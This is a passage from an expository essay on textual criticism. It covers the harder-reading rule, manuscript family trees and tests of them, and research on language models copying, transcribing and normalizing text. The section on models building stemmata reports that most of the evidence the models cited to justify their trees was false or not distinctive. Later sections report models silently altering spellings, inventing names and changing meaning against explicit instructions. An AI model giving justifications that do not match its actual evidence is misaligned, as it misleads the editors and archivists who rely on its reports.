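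Suppose an author could have chosen an easy or a hard wording at 10,000 places in a text, and chose the hard one at 100 of them. Copyists who simplify 2 percent of hard wordings and complicate 0.5 percent of easy ones, as in the earlier example, would simplify 2 of the 100 hard wordings and complicate about 50 of the 9,900 easy ones. Changes toward difficulty would outnumber changes away from it by about 25 to 1, even though these copyists are four times as likely to simplify a hard wording as to complicate an easy one. Wilson's ratio of 30 to 1 is therefore compatible with a strong habit of removing difficulties.

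However, an editor who always chose the harder reading at those 52 places would be wrong at 50 of them. The 4-to-1 odds hold only if the author was equally likely to have written either reading, but in this text he wrote the easy one 99 times out of 100. The editor needs some other reason to take the hard reading seriously, such as support from several early and unrelated manuscripts. Le Clerc's version of the rule included this safeguard, because he considered difficulty only after finding the readings equal in other respects.

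### Three replies to Wilson

Wilson set aside 558 nonsense readings before he compared the 244 harder readings with the eight easier ones, so the usual reply, that the rule never applied to nonsense, doesn't explain his result. A better reply is that many of the 244 may still be too implausible for an editor to accept. Martin West warned against confusing a more difficult reading with a more unlikely one, and Griesbach wanted a reading that only seemed false.

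Codex Washingtonianus has several readings that would fail this test. At Mark 8:14, the disciples go off to get bread while already in a boat crossing the lake. At Mark 9:24, the supposedly mute evil spirit, instead of the boy's father, cries out "I believe; help my unbelief". At Mark 13:33, the Son knows when the end will come, which contradicts the previous verse. A competent editor would probably reject all three. These examples come from Wilson's discussion of work by Hurtado and are outside Wilson's 11 chapters. Wilson's table doesn't separate harder readings that a careful editor would accept from those they would reject, so it can't measure how well the stricter rule works.

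Washingtonianus is also a problem for defenders of the rule who argue that nobody complicates a text on purpose. Wilson and Hurtado agree that these changes look deliberate, so even a copyist who tried to improve a text could make it harder. Wilson adds that harder readings can also come from lapses of attention and from changes made in stages, where one copyist made an error and another repaired it badly.

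At Mark 3:21, Washingtonianus says that people are followers of Jesus, where the usual text says that he is out of his mind. Wilson calls the Washingtonianus reading harder because it no longer explains why Jesus's relatives come to seize him, but a devout copyist might well have found it easier. If the harder reading is the one a copyist would have wanted to change, "out of his mind" has the better claim to be the harder one. Wilson's method may therefore count some pious corrections as increases in difficulty, although he thinks this change began as an attempt to make sense of a garbled word.

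A second reply is that easier readings may have spread. If later copyists preferred them, they would appear in many manuscripts and so would not be counted in a study of singular readings. To test this, Wilson examined readings found in two or three manuscripts. Easier sense accounts for 0.5 percent of them, compared with 0.4 percent of singular readings, and he sees no sign of the predicted increase.

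The table does show a slight shift in the predicted direction. Harder sense outnumbers easier sense by 16 to 1 in this group, down from about 30 to 1, and smoother style rises from 8 to 13 percent of the total. But the two ratios are based on only four and eight easier readings, so the drop is weak evidence. Nonsense falls from 24 to 7 percent, perhaps because copyists were less likely to reproduce it.

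Two or three manuscripts are also weak evidence of what happened over centuries. Editors usually apply the rule to readings that many manuscripts share. These readings are difficult to study directly, because nobody can count the changes that made the text easier without first deciding which reading is original. Using the harder-reading rule to decide would assume the answer.

The third reply is that correctors removed difficulties from manuscripts, even if the original copyists created them. Wilson agrees that they did. In his table, correctors changed 17 percent of the readings with harder sense and none of the eight with easier sense, and 17 percent of the harsher readings but only 10 percent of the smoother ones. In his larger sample, they corrected 17 percent of omissions and 12 percent of additions, though the published records of corrections are incomplete.

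These figures support only part of the reply. Removing a copyist's new mistake usually restores the older text, but the harder-reading rule depends on correctors also having removed difficulties that the author wrote. Someone who corrected by sense, without checking an exemplar, might well have done both, but Wilson's counts mostly record repairs of copyists' mistakes. Of the singular changes of style that correctors introduced themselves, 11 were harsher and 7 were smoother, which gives no sign of a strong preference for smoothness.

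### Compassion or anger at Mark 1:41

Mark 1:41 is a harder case than Mark 1:2 because few manuscripts support the difficult reading. A man with a skin disease asks Jesus to heal him. In nearly all manuscripts Jesus is "moved with compassion", but in Codex Bezae and a few Latin manuscripts he is "angry".

It is much easier to see why a copyist would replace anger with compassion than why one would do the opposite. Matthew and Luke tell the story without either word. That might be because Mark's text had "angry", since both also leave out the anger that Mark attributes to Jesus at 3:5.

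On the other hand, copyists left Jesus angry at his opponents in Mark 3:5 and indignant with his disciples in Mark 10:14, so they evidently didn't remove every mention of his anger. Anger at a sick man asking for help is harder to explain than anger at opponents, though. A copyist might also have changed the word to "angry" by accident, anticipating the stern warning Jesus gives the man two verses later. Some scholars have suggested a confusion between two similar Syriac words, one for pity and one for anger.

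Bezae has Greek and Latin on facing pages, so its Greek reading could have come from the Latin. Griesbach rejected readings that entered Greek manuscripts this way, but according to Bible Research he also cautioned against condemning a manuscript just because it agrees with the Latin.

Suppose an editor thinks that the manuscript evidence favours "compassion" by 10 to 1. If a copyist was four times as likely to change "angry" to "compassion" as the reverse, the odds still favour "compassion" by 10 to 4. The editor would prefer "angry" only if they believed that change was more than ten times as likely as the reverse. Among modern editions, the Nestle-Aland, which most scholars use, prints "moved with compassion", while the SBL Greek New Testament prints "angry".

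## Family trees of manuscripts, tested on copies of known history

An editor can't arrive at odds of 10 to 1 for "compassion" at Mark 1:41 just by counting manuscripts. If a hundred surviving copies all descend from one lost copy, they are evidence only of that copy's wording. A stemma, or family tree of manuscripts, shows which copies are independent of one another, and therefore how many witnesses the editor has.

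Scholars usually name the method for building a stemma after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century German classicist, although he contributed only a small part of it. According to Roelli's handbook, the French medievalist Gaston Paris was the first to apply its central principle systematically, in 1872, and the classicist Paul Maas set out the full system in 1927. The principle is that only shared errors prove that manuscripts belong to the same family. An "error" here is any departure from the original, deliberate or not. Shared correct readings don't prove kinship, because copyists could have preserved them independently.

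### Building a stemma from six copies

Suppose six handwritten copies of an account of a fire survive, but the original is lost. Copy F has this sentence: "At nine Elias smelled smoke, took the brass key from its hook behind the stove and ran across the frozen river to wake the miller." The collation shows where the copies differ.

| Place | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hook | hook | hook | hook behind the stove | hook behind the stove | hook behind the stove |
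| 2 | hurried | hurried | hurried | ran | ran | ran |
| 3 | road | river | road | river | river | river |
| 4 | miller | miller | miller | baker | baker | miller |
| 5 | nine | nine o'clock | nine | nine o'clock | nine | nine |
| 6 | brass | brass | iron | brass | brass | brass |

Many pages later, all six copies mention that the ice held and that the miller came to help. "Road" and "baker" are therefore errors.

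The editor looks for indicative errors, which two copyists are unlikely to make separately and a later copyist is unlikely to undo. "Baker" is a good candidate, because nothing nearby suggests or contradicts it. D and E probably have a common lost exemplar, unless one is a copy of the other. If B, D, E and F each have further errors found in no other copy, none of them can be the exemplar of another surviving copy, because an exemplar's errors would normally have carried over.

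C has every error found in A and one more, "iron". The simplest explanation is that somebody copied C from A. Unless A has since lost a page, the editor sets C aside, because it adds only its own copyist's changes.

The phrase about the stove is harder to judge. Suppose for now that a copyist dropped it. A, B and C then share an omission, which points to a second lost exemplar, and the stemma looks like this:

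- Archetype (lost)
  - First lost copy
    - A
      - C
    - B
  - Second lost copy
    - D
    - E
  - F

The editor can now choose between "ran" and "hurried" without deciding which is the better word. A, B and C count as one witness because they inherited "hurried" from the same lost copy. D and E count as a second, and F as a third. Each reading appears in three manuscripts, but the editor chooses "ran" because two of the three branches have it. The choice doesn't depend on the number of manuscripts or their age, since a late copy may descend from the archetype through a short line of careful copyists.

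This procedure recovers the archetype, which may already contain errors. All three main manuscripts of Seneca's *Apocolocyntosis*, a satire on the dead emperor Claudius, have "fame" where Seneca almost certainly named the *Faba* mime, a lowbrow stage show. Comparing the copies can't restore the name, because it was already missing from the archetype. An editor has to guess it from knowledge of Roman theatre.

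### Why shared readings can't locate the archetype

The stemma depends on the assumption about the stove. If the original had only "from its hook" and a copyist added "behind the stove", then D, E and F would share an innovation, while A and B would have kept the original wording. The copies would still group in the same way, but the archetype would have different branches: A with its copy C, B, and the lost ancestor of D, E and F. "Hurried" would then be the majority reading, by two branches to one, so the assumption about the stove affects the choice of verb.

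Shared readings alone therefore give an unrooted tree, which shows how the copies group but not where the archetype belongs. In the 1920s Henri Quentin, a Benedictine monk who worked on an edition of the Latin Bible, separated the problem of grouping the copies from that of locating the archetype. He compared manuscripts three at a time without asking which readings were errors. If A sometimes agrees with B against C and sometimes with C against B, but B and C never agree against A, then A lies between them. This pattern would result if A was copied from B and C from A, if the copying ran in the reverse order, or if B and C were each copied from A.

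To find the root, an editor needs evidence about which readings came first. An impossible statement or the harder-reading rule may provide it, though the rule is uncertain. The reasoning can become circular, because the editor judges readings to build the stemma and then uses the stemma to judge readings. Roelli compares the process to a spiral, in which the editor understands the manuscripts better on each pass. This is a reasonable defence if the editor starts from the clearest errors and is willing to give up the first stemma.

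### When agreement misleads

B and D both have "nine o'clock", which doesn't fit the tree wherever the root is. Two copyists could easily have made this addition separately, so an editor would treat it as a coincidence. Copyists often make the same harmonization independently too, as they did in copies of Matthew, so harmonizations are poor indicative errors in copies made by monks or by language models.

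Two of the Seneca manuscripts, for example, have the common Latin word *nimium* in place of the rarer *mimum*. Roelli's handbook doesn't accept this as proof of kinship, because two copyists could both have written the word they knew better. It relies instead on a senseless error in the same two manuscripts, *actibus* where Seneca wrote *ac talibus*, because two copyists are less likely to make an odd mistake independently than a plausible one.

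Contamination is harder to deal with. A copyist who has two exemplars can take the better reading from each, which removes the errors that would have shown where the copy came from. The resulting copy may look like the best manuscript. Maas wrote, "No specific has yet been discovered against contamination", using "specific" to mean a medicine.

Contamination leaves a clearer trace when a copyist switched exemplars partway through, because the new copy agrees with one family for several hundred lines and then with another. Elisabetta Tonello and Paolo Trovato found such switches in more than 15 percent of the manuscripts of Dante's *Comedy*. Biologists have a similar problem when genes pass between species. Howe and Windram (2011), in *Phylomemetics*, argue that programs for reconstructing evolution can work directly on manuscripts, but note that a network describes some relationships better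 than a tree.

### Bédier's two-branched trees

Joseph Bédier, a pupil of Gaston Paris, followed the method when he edited the *Lai de l'Ombre*, a short medieval French poem, in 1890. He divided its seven manuscripts into two families, while Paris proposed three. In 1928 Bédier reported that 105 of the 110 stemmata he had collected from editions of French texts split in two at the top.

When a stemma has only two main branches and they disagree, there is no majority, so the editor can choose either reading. Bédier suspected that editors unconsciously wanted this freedom. He thought they first sorted the manuscripts into three or more families, then found reasons to combine them until only two remained. He also pointed out that clear errors become rarer toward the top of a stemma, where they matter most. Instead, he printed one good manuscript and corrected only its obvious mistakes.

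Gianfranco Contini, an Italian scholar, replied that a critical edition is a working hypothesis, which can be the best available without being certain. This is a good answer to Bédier's demand for certainty, but it doesn't explain why so many trees have two branches.

Part of the explanation is that most manuscripts have disappeared. The archetype is by definition a copy from which at least two surviving lines descend. Even if people copied it five times, all but two of those lines may well have died out. *On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) simulated this process, starting with 10,000 original manuscripts for each combination of copying rate and loss rate. At every three-month step, each manuscript had a fixed chance of being copied and a fixed chance of disappearing. Copying stopped after 250 simulated years, and losses continued for another 250.

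In simulations run at the rates that best matched surviving French tales of chivalry, only about 1 percent of manuscripts survived, and 60 to 64 percent of the resulting stemmata had two branches at the top. The program recorded the true genealogies, so editorial bias played no part. Among 117 real stemmata of such tales, 77 percent had two branches at the top, with an uncertainty range of 65 to 86 percent. Camps and colleagues conclude that they have solved Bédier's paradox. Loss seems to explain most of the pattern, but the simulated figure is slightly below the range for real stemmata.

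### Copies with a known history

Nobody can check a stemma of a medieval text against a complete record of who copied what, so researchers have created artificial traditions. Volunteers copy a text by hand, and the organizers record which manuscript each copy was made from, much as an engineer could log a pipeline of language models. In 2004 Matthew Spencer and colleagues published one such tradition with 21 manuscripts, based on an English text of *Parzival*, and another group published a French one with 13. Each text is only about a thousand words long.

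Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä described a larger tradition, called Heinrichi, in 2009. Seventeen volunteers and the organizers used pencil and paper to copy an old Finnish text about the death of Bishop Henry. The organizers withheld some of the copies to imitate lost manuscripts and warned that a copy might have more than one exemplar. The University of Helsinki provides the data online.

To score a reconstructed tree, a program compares it with the true tree for every set of three copies, X, Y and Z. In each tree, it counts the links from X to Z and from Y to Z, ignoring the direction of copying. The reconstructed tree earns a point if the same distance is longer in both trees, or if the two distances are equal in both. It earns half a point if they are equal in only one tree. A graph with no links would score somewhat more than 50 percent, so a score of 82 percent is less impressive than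 it looks.

### Choosing the best-supported tree

Jurczak (2026), in *Testing stemmata against the evidence*, used Heinrichi to compare existing methods with a new one. In his method, every shared reading proposes a family, and the support for a family is the number of places where exactly those witnesses share a reading. Two families cross if some witnesses belong to both, some only to one, some only to the other, and some to neither. Crossing families can't belong to the same tree. The program finds the set of compatible families with the greatest total support. In symbols, it maximizes

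Σ w(f) × y(f), subject to y(f) + y(g) ≤ 1 whenever families f and g cross,

where w(f) is the support for family f, and y(f) is 1 if the program keeps the family and 0 if it doesn't.

In the fire example, the family ABC has a support of 2, from "hook" and "hurried". AC, DE and BD have 1 each. BD crosses both ABC and DE, so the program can keep ABC, AC and DE for a total of 4, or BD and AC for a total of 2. It chooses the first set and rejects BD, which came from the coincidence over "nine o'clock".

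The program can prove that no compatible set has more support, but the best-supported tree isn't necessarily the true one. Every place has equal weight, so a trivial spelling difference counts as much as a missing paragraph. If a single omission affects several places in the collation, the program counts it several times. The program always produces a tree, so contamination appears only as families that it rejects.

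Jurczak also tested the methods on a real text, the story of the martyrdom of Donatus of Arezzo. Pierluigi Licciardello's 2018 edition uses 54 manuscripts, which he grouped into 12 named families. The table shows how many of these families each method recovered exactly. Neighbour joining builds a tree from the differences between pairs of texts. Maximum parsimony looks for the tree that requires the fewest changes, and the Bayesian method estimates which trees are most probable under a model of change. Semstem and RHM were designed specifically for manuscripts, and RHM looks for the tree that lets the texts be stored most compactly.

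| Method | Heinrichi score (%) | Donatus families recovered (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour joining | 67.9 | 8 |
| Weighted indicative errors | 68.6 | 9 |
| RHM | 77.8–83.1 | not tested |
| Exact method | 79.1–82.3 | 8–10 |
| Maximum parsimony | 81.7 | 9 |
| Semstem | 81.1–83.9 | 5–6 |
| Bayesian method | 82.2 | 8 |

On Heinrichi, most of the methods do about equally well. The exact method has a range of scores because 12 different trees have the same maximum support from the readings. The program that gives extra weight to likely indicative errors does hardly better than neighbour joining. But it only imitates an editor's judgement statistically, so its low score doesn't show how well human editors would do.

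The Donatus results are weaker evidence. Licciardello's notes often cite a whole family by a single letter, which Jurczak replaced with the names of its members. The data therefore contain part of Licciardello's grouping. When Jurczak left the letters in place, no method recovered more than two families.

### An evidence map for an existing stemma

Jurczak's method is more useful for checking a stemma that an editor has already drawn. His evidence map lists each family's support, the combined support of the families that cross it, and its stability. To measure stability, the program repeatedly draws places at random from the collation, allowing repeats, and builds a new tree from each sample. Stability is the share of these trees that contain the family.

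For Donatus, one pair of manuscripts shares 188 readings that no other manuscript has, and the pair appears in every tree. A family of 13 manuscripts has eight such readings but appears in 91 percent of the trees. At the top of the stemma, Licciardello placed a family of 29 manuscripts that has no supporting readings, while the families that conflict with it have a combined support of 805.

This doesn't prove the large family is wrong. A reading drops out of the count if even one member lost or corrected it, so large families tend to have little support. The crossing families may also conflict with one another. An editor could have inferred the family from many partial agreements, but a reader can't confirm it from the printed variants alone.

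The map can also identify a particular manuscript to re-examine. One of Licciardello's families has four manuscripts, and it appears in only 18 percent of the trees. If L5 is left out, the other three form a family in 99 percent of the trees. Licciardello's notes record six places where the family shares a reading "except L5", but the map brings these scattered exceptions together and shows that L5 may belong elsewhere.

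A later edition provided a better test of the map. Theodor Mommsen's 1882 edition of the *Getica*, a history of the Goths, divides the manuscripts into three groups and gives two of them a common ancestor. Jurczak found only two readings that supported this ancestor and 167 that linked one of those two groups to the third. He also found that one manuscript didn't fit where Mommsen had put it. He then read Antonino Grillone's modern edition for the first time and found that it had changed Mommsen's stemma at the same two points. Grillone had access to a manuscript that Mommsen didn't know, so the agreement is useful outside support for the map, although it comes from only one text.

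### Fourteen printed editions

To test Bédier's suspicion more widely, Jurczak examined a German series of Latin texts published between 1877 and 1919. Fourteen of its 71 texts met the criteria he had set in advance for a clear division at the top of the family tree and enough usable evidence. He called a division supported if every branch with more than one manuscript was a stable family, contradicted if a stable family crossed one of the branches, and silent otherwise.

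The test supported four divisions, contradicted four and gave no evidence either way on six. In Victor of Vita's history of a persecution, three manuscripts on one side of the division share 149 departures from the printed text. In the works of Ennodius, the editor separated one manuscript from all the others, but it shares 211 departures with two of them. All four supported divisions separate a single manuscript from the rest, so only one branch in each had to pass the test.

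Jurczak's counting method may explain some of the lack of support for branches. He looked for manuscripts that share departures from the printed text. If an editor usually printed the readings of one branch, that branch's manuscripts will rarely share departures, so the branch will have little support even if it is real.

The editors' divisions did much better than random ones, most of which the evidence contradicted, because the editors had identified the smaller families correctly. But their divisions had no better support than others that kept all the stable families intact. Bédier was therefore largely right about the limits of the evidence, but these results don't show why the editors preferred two branches.

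In this series and a related one, 90 of the 94 stemmata with a clear top division (96 percent) have two branches. The Hebrew scholar Michael Weitzman's earlier model of copying and loss predicts about 71 percent for Latin texts. Three editors drew 70 of the 94 stemmata, so their personal habits could have had a large effect.

Jurczak suggests another cause, which doesn't depend on the editors' motives. Suppose that three people copy an archetype independently, and that at each of 1,000 places, any two of them have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the same error. In about 95 percent of such cases, at least one pair will share an error. A method that accepts every unopposed family will then join two of the three copies, and a true three-way division will look like a two-way one. Longer texts make the problem worse because they allow more coincidences. Jurczak proposes accepting a family only if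 it has more support than coincidence would produce.

The *Lai de l'Ombre*, the poem Bédier edited, shows how much the root depends on the editor. Jurczak found a stable unrooted tree in its variants. Paris's grouping conflicts with this tree, but Bédier's two families and Quentin's three main branches are the same tree with the root in different places. When Jurczak counted departures from Bédier's printed text, the root with the most support was a third one, which separates manuscripts A and B from the rest. Its support was 276, compared with 258 for Bédier's root and 255 for Quentin's.

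But Bédier had printed A's text, so wherever A and B preserved it, any agreement among the other five manuscripts counted as a shared departure. When Jurczak counted departures from the majority reading instead, all three positions for the root tied, which showed that the earlier result had depended on the choice of reference text.

### Language models as builders of stemmata

Jurczak gave the Heinrichi and Donatus collations to fifteen language models, with random labels in place of the manuscripts' names. He asked each model to propose families in a fixed format and ran it three times on each text, at its highest reasoning setting. Some models returned no usable tree.

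Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 83.3 percent on Heinrichi in its first three runs, slightly above the best tree from the exact method. It scored between 77.3 and 84.3 in three extra runs, for an average of 82.5 over all six. The next best model on Heinrichi, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 72.0, and the weakest model that produced a usable tree averaged 52.0. Claude Fable 5.2 also recovered eight or nine of the Donatus families.

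Fable may have recognized Heinrichi, because the true tree has been online for years. The random labels hid only the names of the copies, so their readings could still identify the tradition, and Jurczak didn't run a control with a new or scrambled one. This objection applies less to the Donatus result, since Licciardello's stemma is in a copyrighted book, but that result measures only agreement with Licciardello's stemma.

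The models were much worse at justifying their trees. Eight of them cited evidence that a program could check against the collation, such as a reading that certain manuscripts supposedly shared. Of 306 such claims, 63 percent were true of every manuscript named and 30 percent were true of only some. Even a true claim may not set the named manuscripts apart. In the fire example, A, B and C all have "miller", but so does F. Only 41 percent of the claims were both true and distinctive.

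| Model | Heinrichi score (%) | Claims | True of every manuscript named | True and distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 34 | 25 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.0 | 95 | 58 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7 | 57.7 | 31 | 28 | 28 |
| All eight models | – | 306 | 192 | 125 |

Fable built the best trees, but only five of its 34 claims would help an editor defend them. Grok 4.7 cited the most reliable evidence but built one of the weakest trees. A model's explanation was therefore a poor guide to the quality of its tree. Jurczak suggests that a model could propose families of manuscripts while the exact method checks which are compatible and lists the readings that support each.

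## One source copied, transcribed or summarized by a model

Researchers who study a language model can keep the exemplar, so they can compare the copy directly with it instead of relying on singular readings. Which differences are errors still depends on the task. A copy must keep everything, including mistakes, so changing "recieved" to "received" is always an error. A transcription, which turns the writing in an image into digital text, follows a stated policy that may preserve old spellings or modernize them. The same change is an error there only if the policy preserves spelling. A summary must omit most of its source, and the change rarely matters in one.

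### Repeating a sentence that contains a mistake

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, invited people to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. One of them, Resisting Correction, is close to a copyist's job. The model must repeat its input, after seeing a few sentences copied correctly. The last sentence contains something odd, such as a typo ("prios" for "priors"), a grammatical slip or a changed word in a famous quotation. The prompt stops just before the model would copy the odd word, and the test compares the probabilities the model gives to that word and to the corrected one.

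Small models usually preferred the faithful word, while larger ones preferred the correction more often. Accuracy fell more steeply with size in two families of models that had extra training on responses people had rated highly, although this training is supposed to help models follow instructions. In a few other families, accuracy began to recover at the largest sizes, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model was more accurate than its smallest.

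In a related task, Memo Trap, the model must give a quotation an unexpected ending. Given an instruction to write a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", it should choose "heavy" over "fonder". GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

These scores don't measure how often models correct text in ordinary copying. A model that gives "priors" a probability of 3 percent and "prios" 2 percent fails the item, although it would most likely have written something else. The task also doesn't test the reverse case, where the source has "priors" and the model could write "prios", though models presumably make that change very rarely. The models tested are several generations old. Still, the results show that what a model learned in training can outweigh the text in its prompt, even when it is told only to repeat that text.

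### Copying errors that have other causes

Newer models also make copying mistakes, but many of these are unrelated to smoothing. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a passage in a long document and reproduce it exactly. A single wrong character counted as failure. Three small models averaged a success rate of 77 percent on computer code, 62 percent on scientific articles, 55 percent on random strings and 14 percent on contracts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reached 56 percent on contracts.

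The contract task also required the model to choose the right clause, stop at its end and put it in a structured format. After more training on such tasks, the small models averaged 95 percent on contracts, so many of the original failures probably came from these other requirements. Some errors even made a familiar form less familiar. In one random key, a model changed "IPv", a common abbreviation in computing, to "Ipv".

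To see where copying goes wrong, Zhang and colleagues calculated a margin for each token:

margin = score of the source's next token − highest score of any other token.

The scores are the model's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities. The margin therefore equals the natural logarithm of P(source token) / P(strongest rival). A program that always picks the most probable token copies correctly when the margin is positive. If the source's token has a probability of 45 percent and a rival has 50 percent, the margin is ln(0.45/0.50), or about −0.11, so the program picks the rival.

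In Qwen3-8B, one of the small models, most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins, while the errors were concentrated near zero. A learned expectation only slightly stronger than the source can therefore change a copy at the few places where the model is already close to writing something else.

Larger models can also lose track of their position when copying. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copied long strings of two repeated symbols. Accuracy often fell well below 50 percent on the longer strings. In another test, they repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 symbols long and then changed some symbols at random. The models did worse when more of the repetitions were left intact.

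Their explanation is that models partly find their place by matching the last few symbols they wrote with the same symbols in the source. If that sequence occurs in many places, the model may continue from the wrong one. Copyists made a similar mistake when their eyes jumped between identical phrases. A test for harmonization should therefore avoid repetitive passages, or it will count these mistakes as changes of wording.

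An experiment in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) suggests that models have partly separate ways of copying words and restating their sense. The original OLMo-2-7B repeated a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* exactly. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and with 32 heads that copy individual tokens switched off, the model paraphrased the sentence instead. Nabokov's narrator rereads his own comments on a poet's lines, but in the paraphrase he rereads the lines themselves. This change is easy to miss because the paraphrase is fluent and keeps most of the imagery. The paraphrasing resembles Colwell's description of the copyist of P45, who reproduced the thought more than the exact words.

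### Transcribing words that look wrong

The best recent measurements of unrequested correction come from transcription. Older programs for reading text in images mostly recognize the shapes of letters. Vision-language models, which combine image processing with a language model, can also use what they have learned about words. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems of both kinds on pages with deliberately altered words. They scrambled the inner letters of some words, replaced letters in others with similar-looking ones, and turned others into random strings. Each type of alteration affected about 5 percent of the characters on a page, and all the text was clearly legible.

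Most of the general-purpose models were told to extract all the text, with no mention of spelling mistakes. The table shows results for scrambled words on 500 English pages. The last column multiplies the error rate by the share of errors that restored the original word, so its rates are approximate.

| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly (%) | Share of those errors that restored the original (%) | Scrambled words restored (%) |
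|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4 | 46 | 4.8 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8 | 59 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0 | 31 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Tesseract (older type) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

All of these systems copied most of the scrambled words correctly, but when olmOCR made a mistake, it usually restored the normal spelling. Gemini-3-Flash, also a general-purpose model, never restored the normal spelling, so using a language model to read doesn't always produce this tendency. Larger models weren't consistently better. In two families that Lee and colleagues tested at several sizes, models with about 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) were more sensitive to altered text than those with 2 billion, but still larger models showed no steady trend.

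In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-4B read one highlighted word at a time. It restored 20 of 409 scrambled words, or 4.9 percent, and 6.0 percent of words with look-alike letters. This is about four times its rate on whole pages, perhaps because a question about a single word encourages the model to name a real one. It never restored a word that had been replaced by a random string, which contains no clue to the original. It restored 8 to 10 percent of words with four to six letters and none with eight or more.

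The model made no restorations in random strings, which supports the idea that a model corrects a word when it can still recognize it. The researchers compared the model's internal activity for each scrambled word with its activity for the original. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter of the sample where the activity was most similar. In several layers, the model also attended more to altered words than to normal ones, so it hadn't simply missed them.

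For two models, the extra errors caused by altered text fell by roughly 30 to 50 percent when the prompt said that the page might contain typos and told the model not to correct them. But Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered pages rose from 0.29 to 0.66 percent. An instruction to copy exactly therefore helps but doesn't guarantee an exact copy.

Altered words also disrupted the transcription of nearby words. Qwen3-VL-4B mistranscribed 0.4 percent of words on clean pages, but 2.9 percent of the unaltered words on pages where other words were scrambled. Researchers who check only the words they altered would miss these errors.

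Sometimes the correction is wrong. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, a 2026 study of DeepSeek-OCR, gives an example in which the model reads "ayreadl" as "already", the original word, but reads "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". A reader would find nothing odd about "expected" but would have recognized "eepetadr" as an error. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a training method that strengthens a vision-language model's command of language. The resulting model misread 11 of 50 items in a test of meaningless text and turned "PEAEC" into "peace".

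Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a similar contrast in printed editions of Ancient Greek. When they altered the letters in passages, the share of characters that each system got wrong rose by 13 to 42 percentage points for five vision-language models, but by only 3 to 6 points for two older programs. Changing the order of the words made almost no difference, so the models seem to have relied more on expectations about individual words than about whole sentences.

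These figures don't show how many errors restored a real word. Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that unfamiliar letter sequences may simply be harder for the models to read. They also tested how much three of the models depended on the image when producing a wrong but real Greek word. For olmOCR, such words remained fairly probable without the image, which suggests guessing. For Qwen3-VL-8B, such words depended on the image more than ordinary letter confusions did. The same kind of mistake can therefore have different causes in different models.

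### Old spellings and invented names

The transcription policy matters more for real historical documents, because an unfamiliar spelling may have been normal at the time. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (Clérice, Bawden and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three policies. A graphetic transcription records each variant letter shape. A graphemic one merges variant shapes of the same letter but keeps abbreviations. A normalized one expands abbreviations and adds modern features such as word spacing and punctuation.

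An editor normalizing a text should expand an abbreviation only if the context shows what it stands for. In a medical text, "G. dixit" ("G. said") can become "Galenus dixit", because G. is the physician Galen. The initial in "S. Parisiensis" should stay if nothing shows whether it stands for Stephanus, Severinus or someone else. A program trained to complete abbreviations may guess anyway. Clérice and colleagues cite a system that expanded "dia" to the Latin for "deacon" where it stood for "devil".

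They also describe work by Bottaioli and colleagues (2024) on digitized birth certificates. Models trained to transcribe and normalize middle names sometimes added one for a person who had none. This would be harmonization to general expectation if the models had learned that people usually have middle names. Adding the name is an error under any policy, because normalizing a name doesn't include inventing one.

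Models can also modernize when the policy forbids it. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, and TrOCR, a model built to read text, on eighteenth-century printed lines with their original spelling. Qwen changed "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ", while TrOCR mostly split joined letters, such as the "æ" in "Cæsar". The two systems normalized at similar rates overall and differed mainly in what they changed.

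A transcription with a low error rate can still contain serious changes of meaning. Qwen got fewer characters wrong than TrOCR (0.60 percent compared with 1.05 percent), but some of its mistakes were harder to notice. It once replaced "rigorously enforced" with "merely enforced", which is good English and means nearly the opposite. TrOCR more often produced visible nonsense, such as "fummened" for "fummoned" ("summoned" printed with a long *s*, which looks like an *f*).

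Archivists in Uruguay need reliable transcriptions of records from the country's military dictatorship, which investigators use to establish what happened to its victims. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 17 systems on 175 pages of these records. They told the systems that accepted custom instructions to preserve spelling, not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelled "avejas" (bees) but left "permamentes" (permanent) alone. Other models added names to lists, replaced people and countries with different ones, or wrote plausible words where the page was illegible.

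The study describes these errors without counting them, so it can't show how common they are. The inconsistent spelling corrections resemble the irregular changes that Pardee called reflexive. But a replaced name isn't necessarily a harmonization. To count it as one, a researcher would need to show that the new name was more common or expected than the old one.

If the policy calls for modern spelling, modernizing is correct. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), most models were more than 97 percent accurate at modernizing Early Modern English, though one changed a proper name against explicit instructions. Other changes go beyond spelling. *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (Domingo and Casacuberta, 2025) reports that three out of four older systems tested on seventeenth-century Spanish plays changed "Salid fuera" ("Go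 outside", a command) to "Salí fuera" ("I went outside"). Both spellings are modern, so the policy did not require the change.

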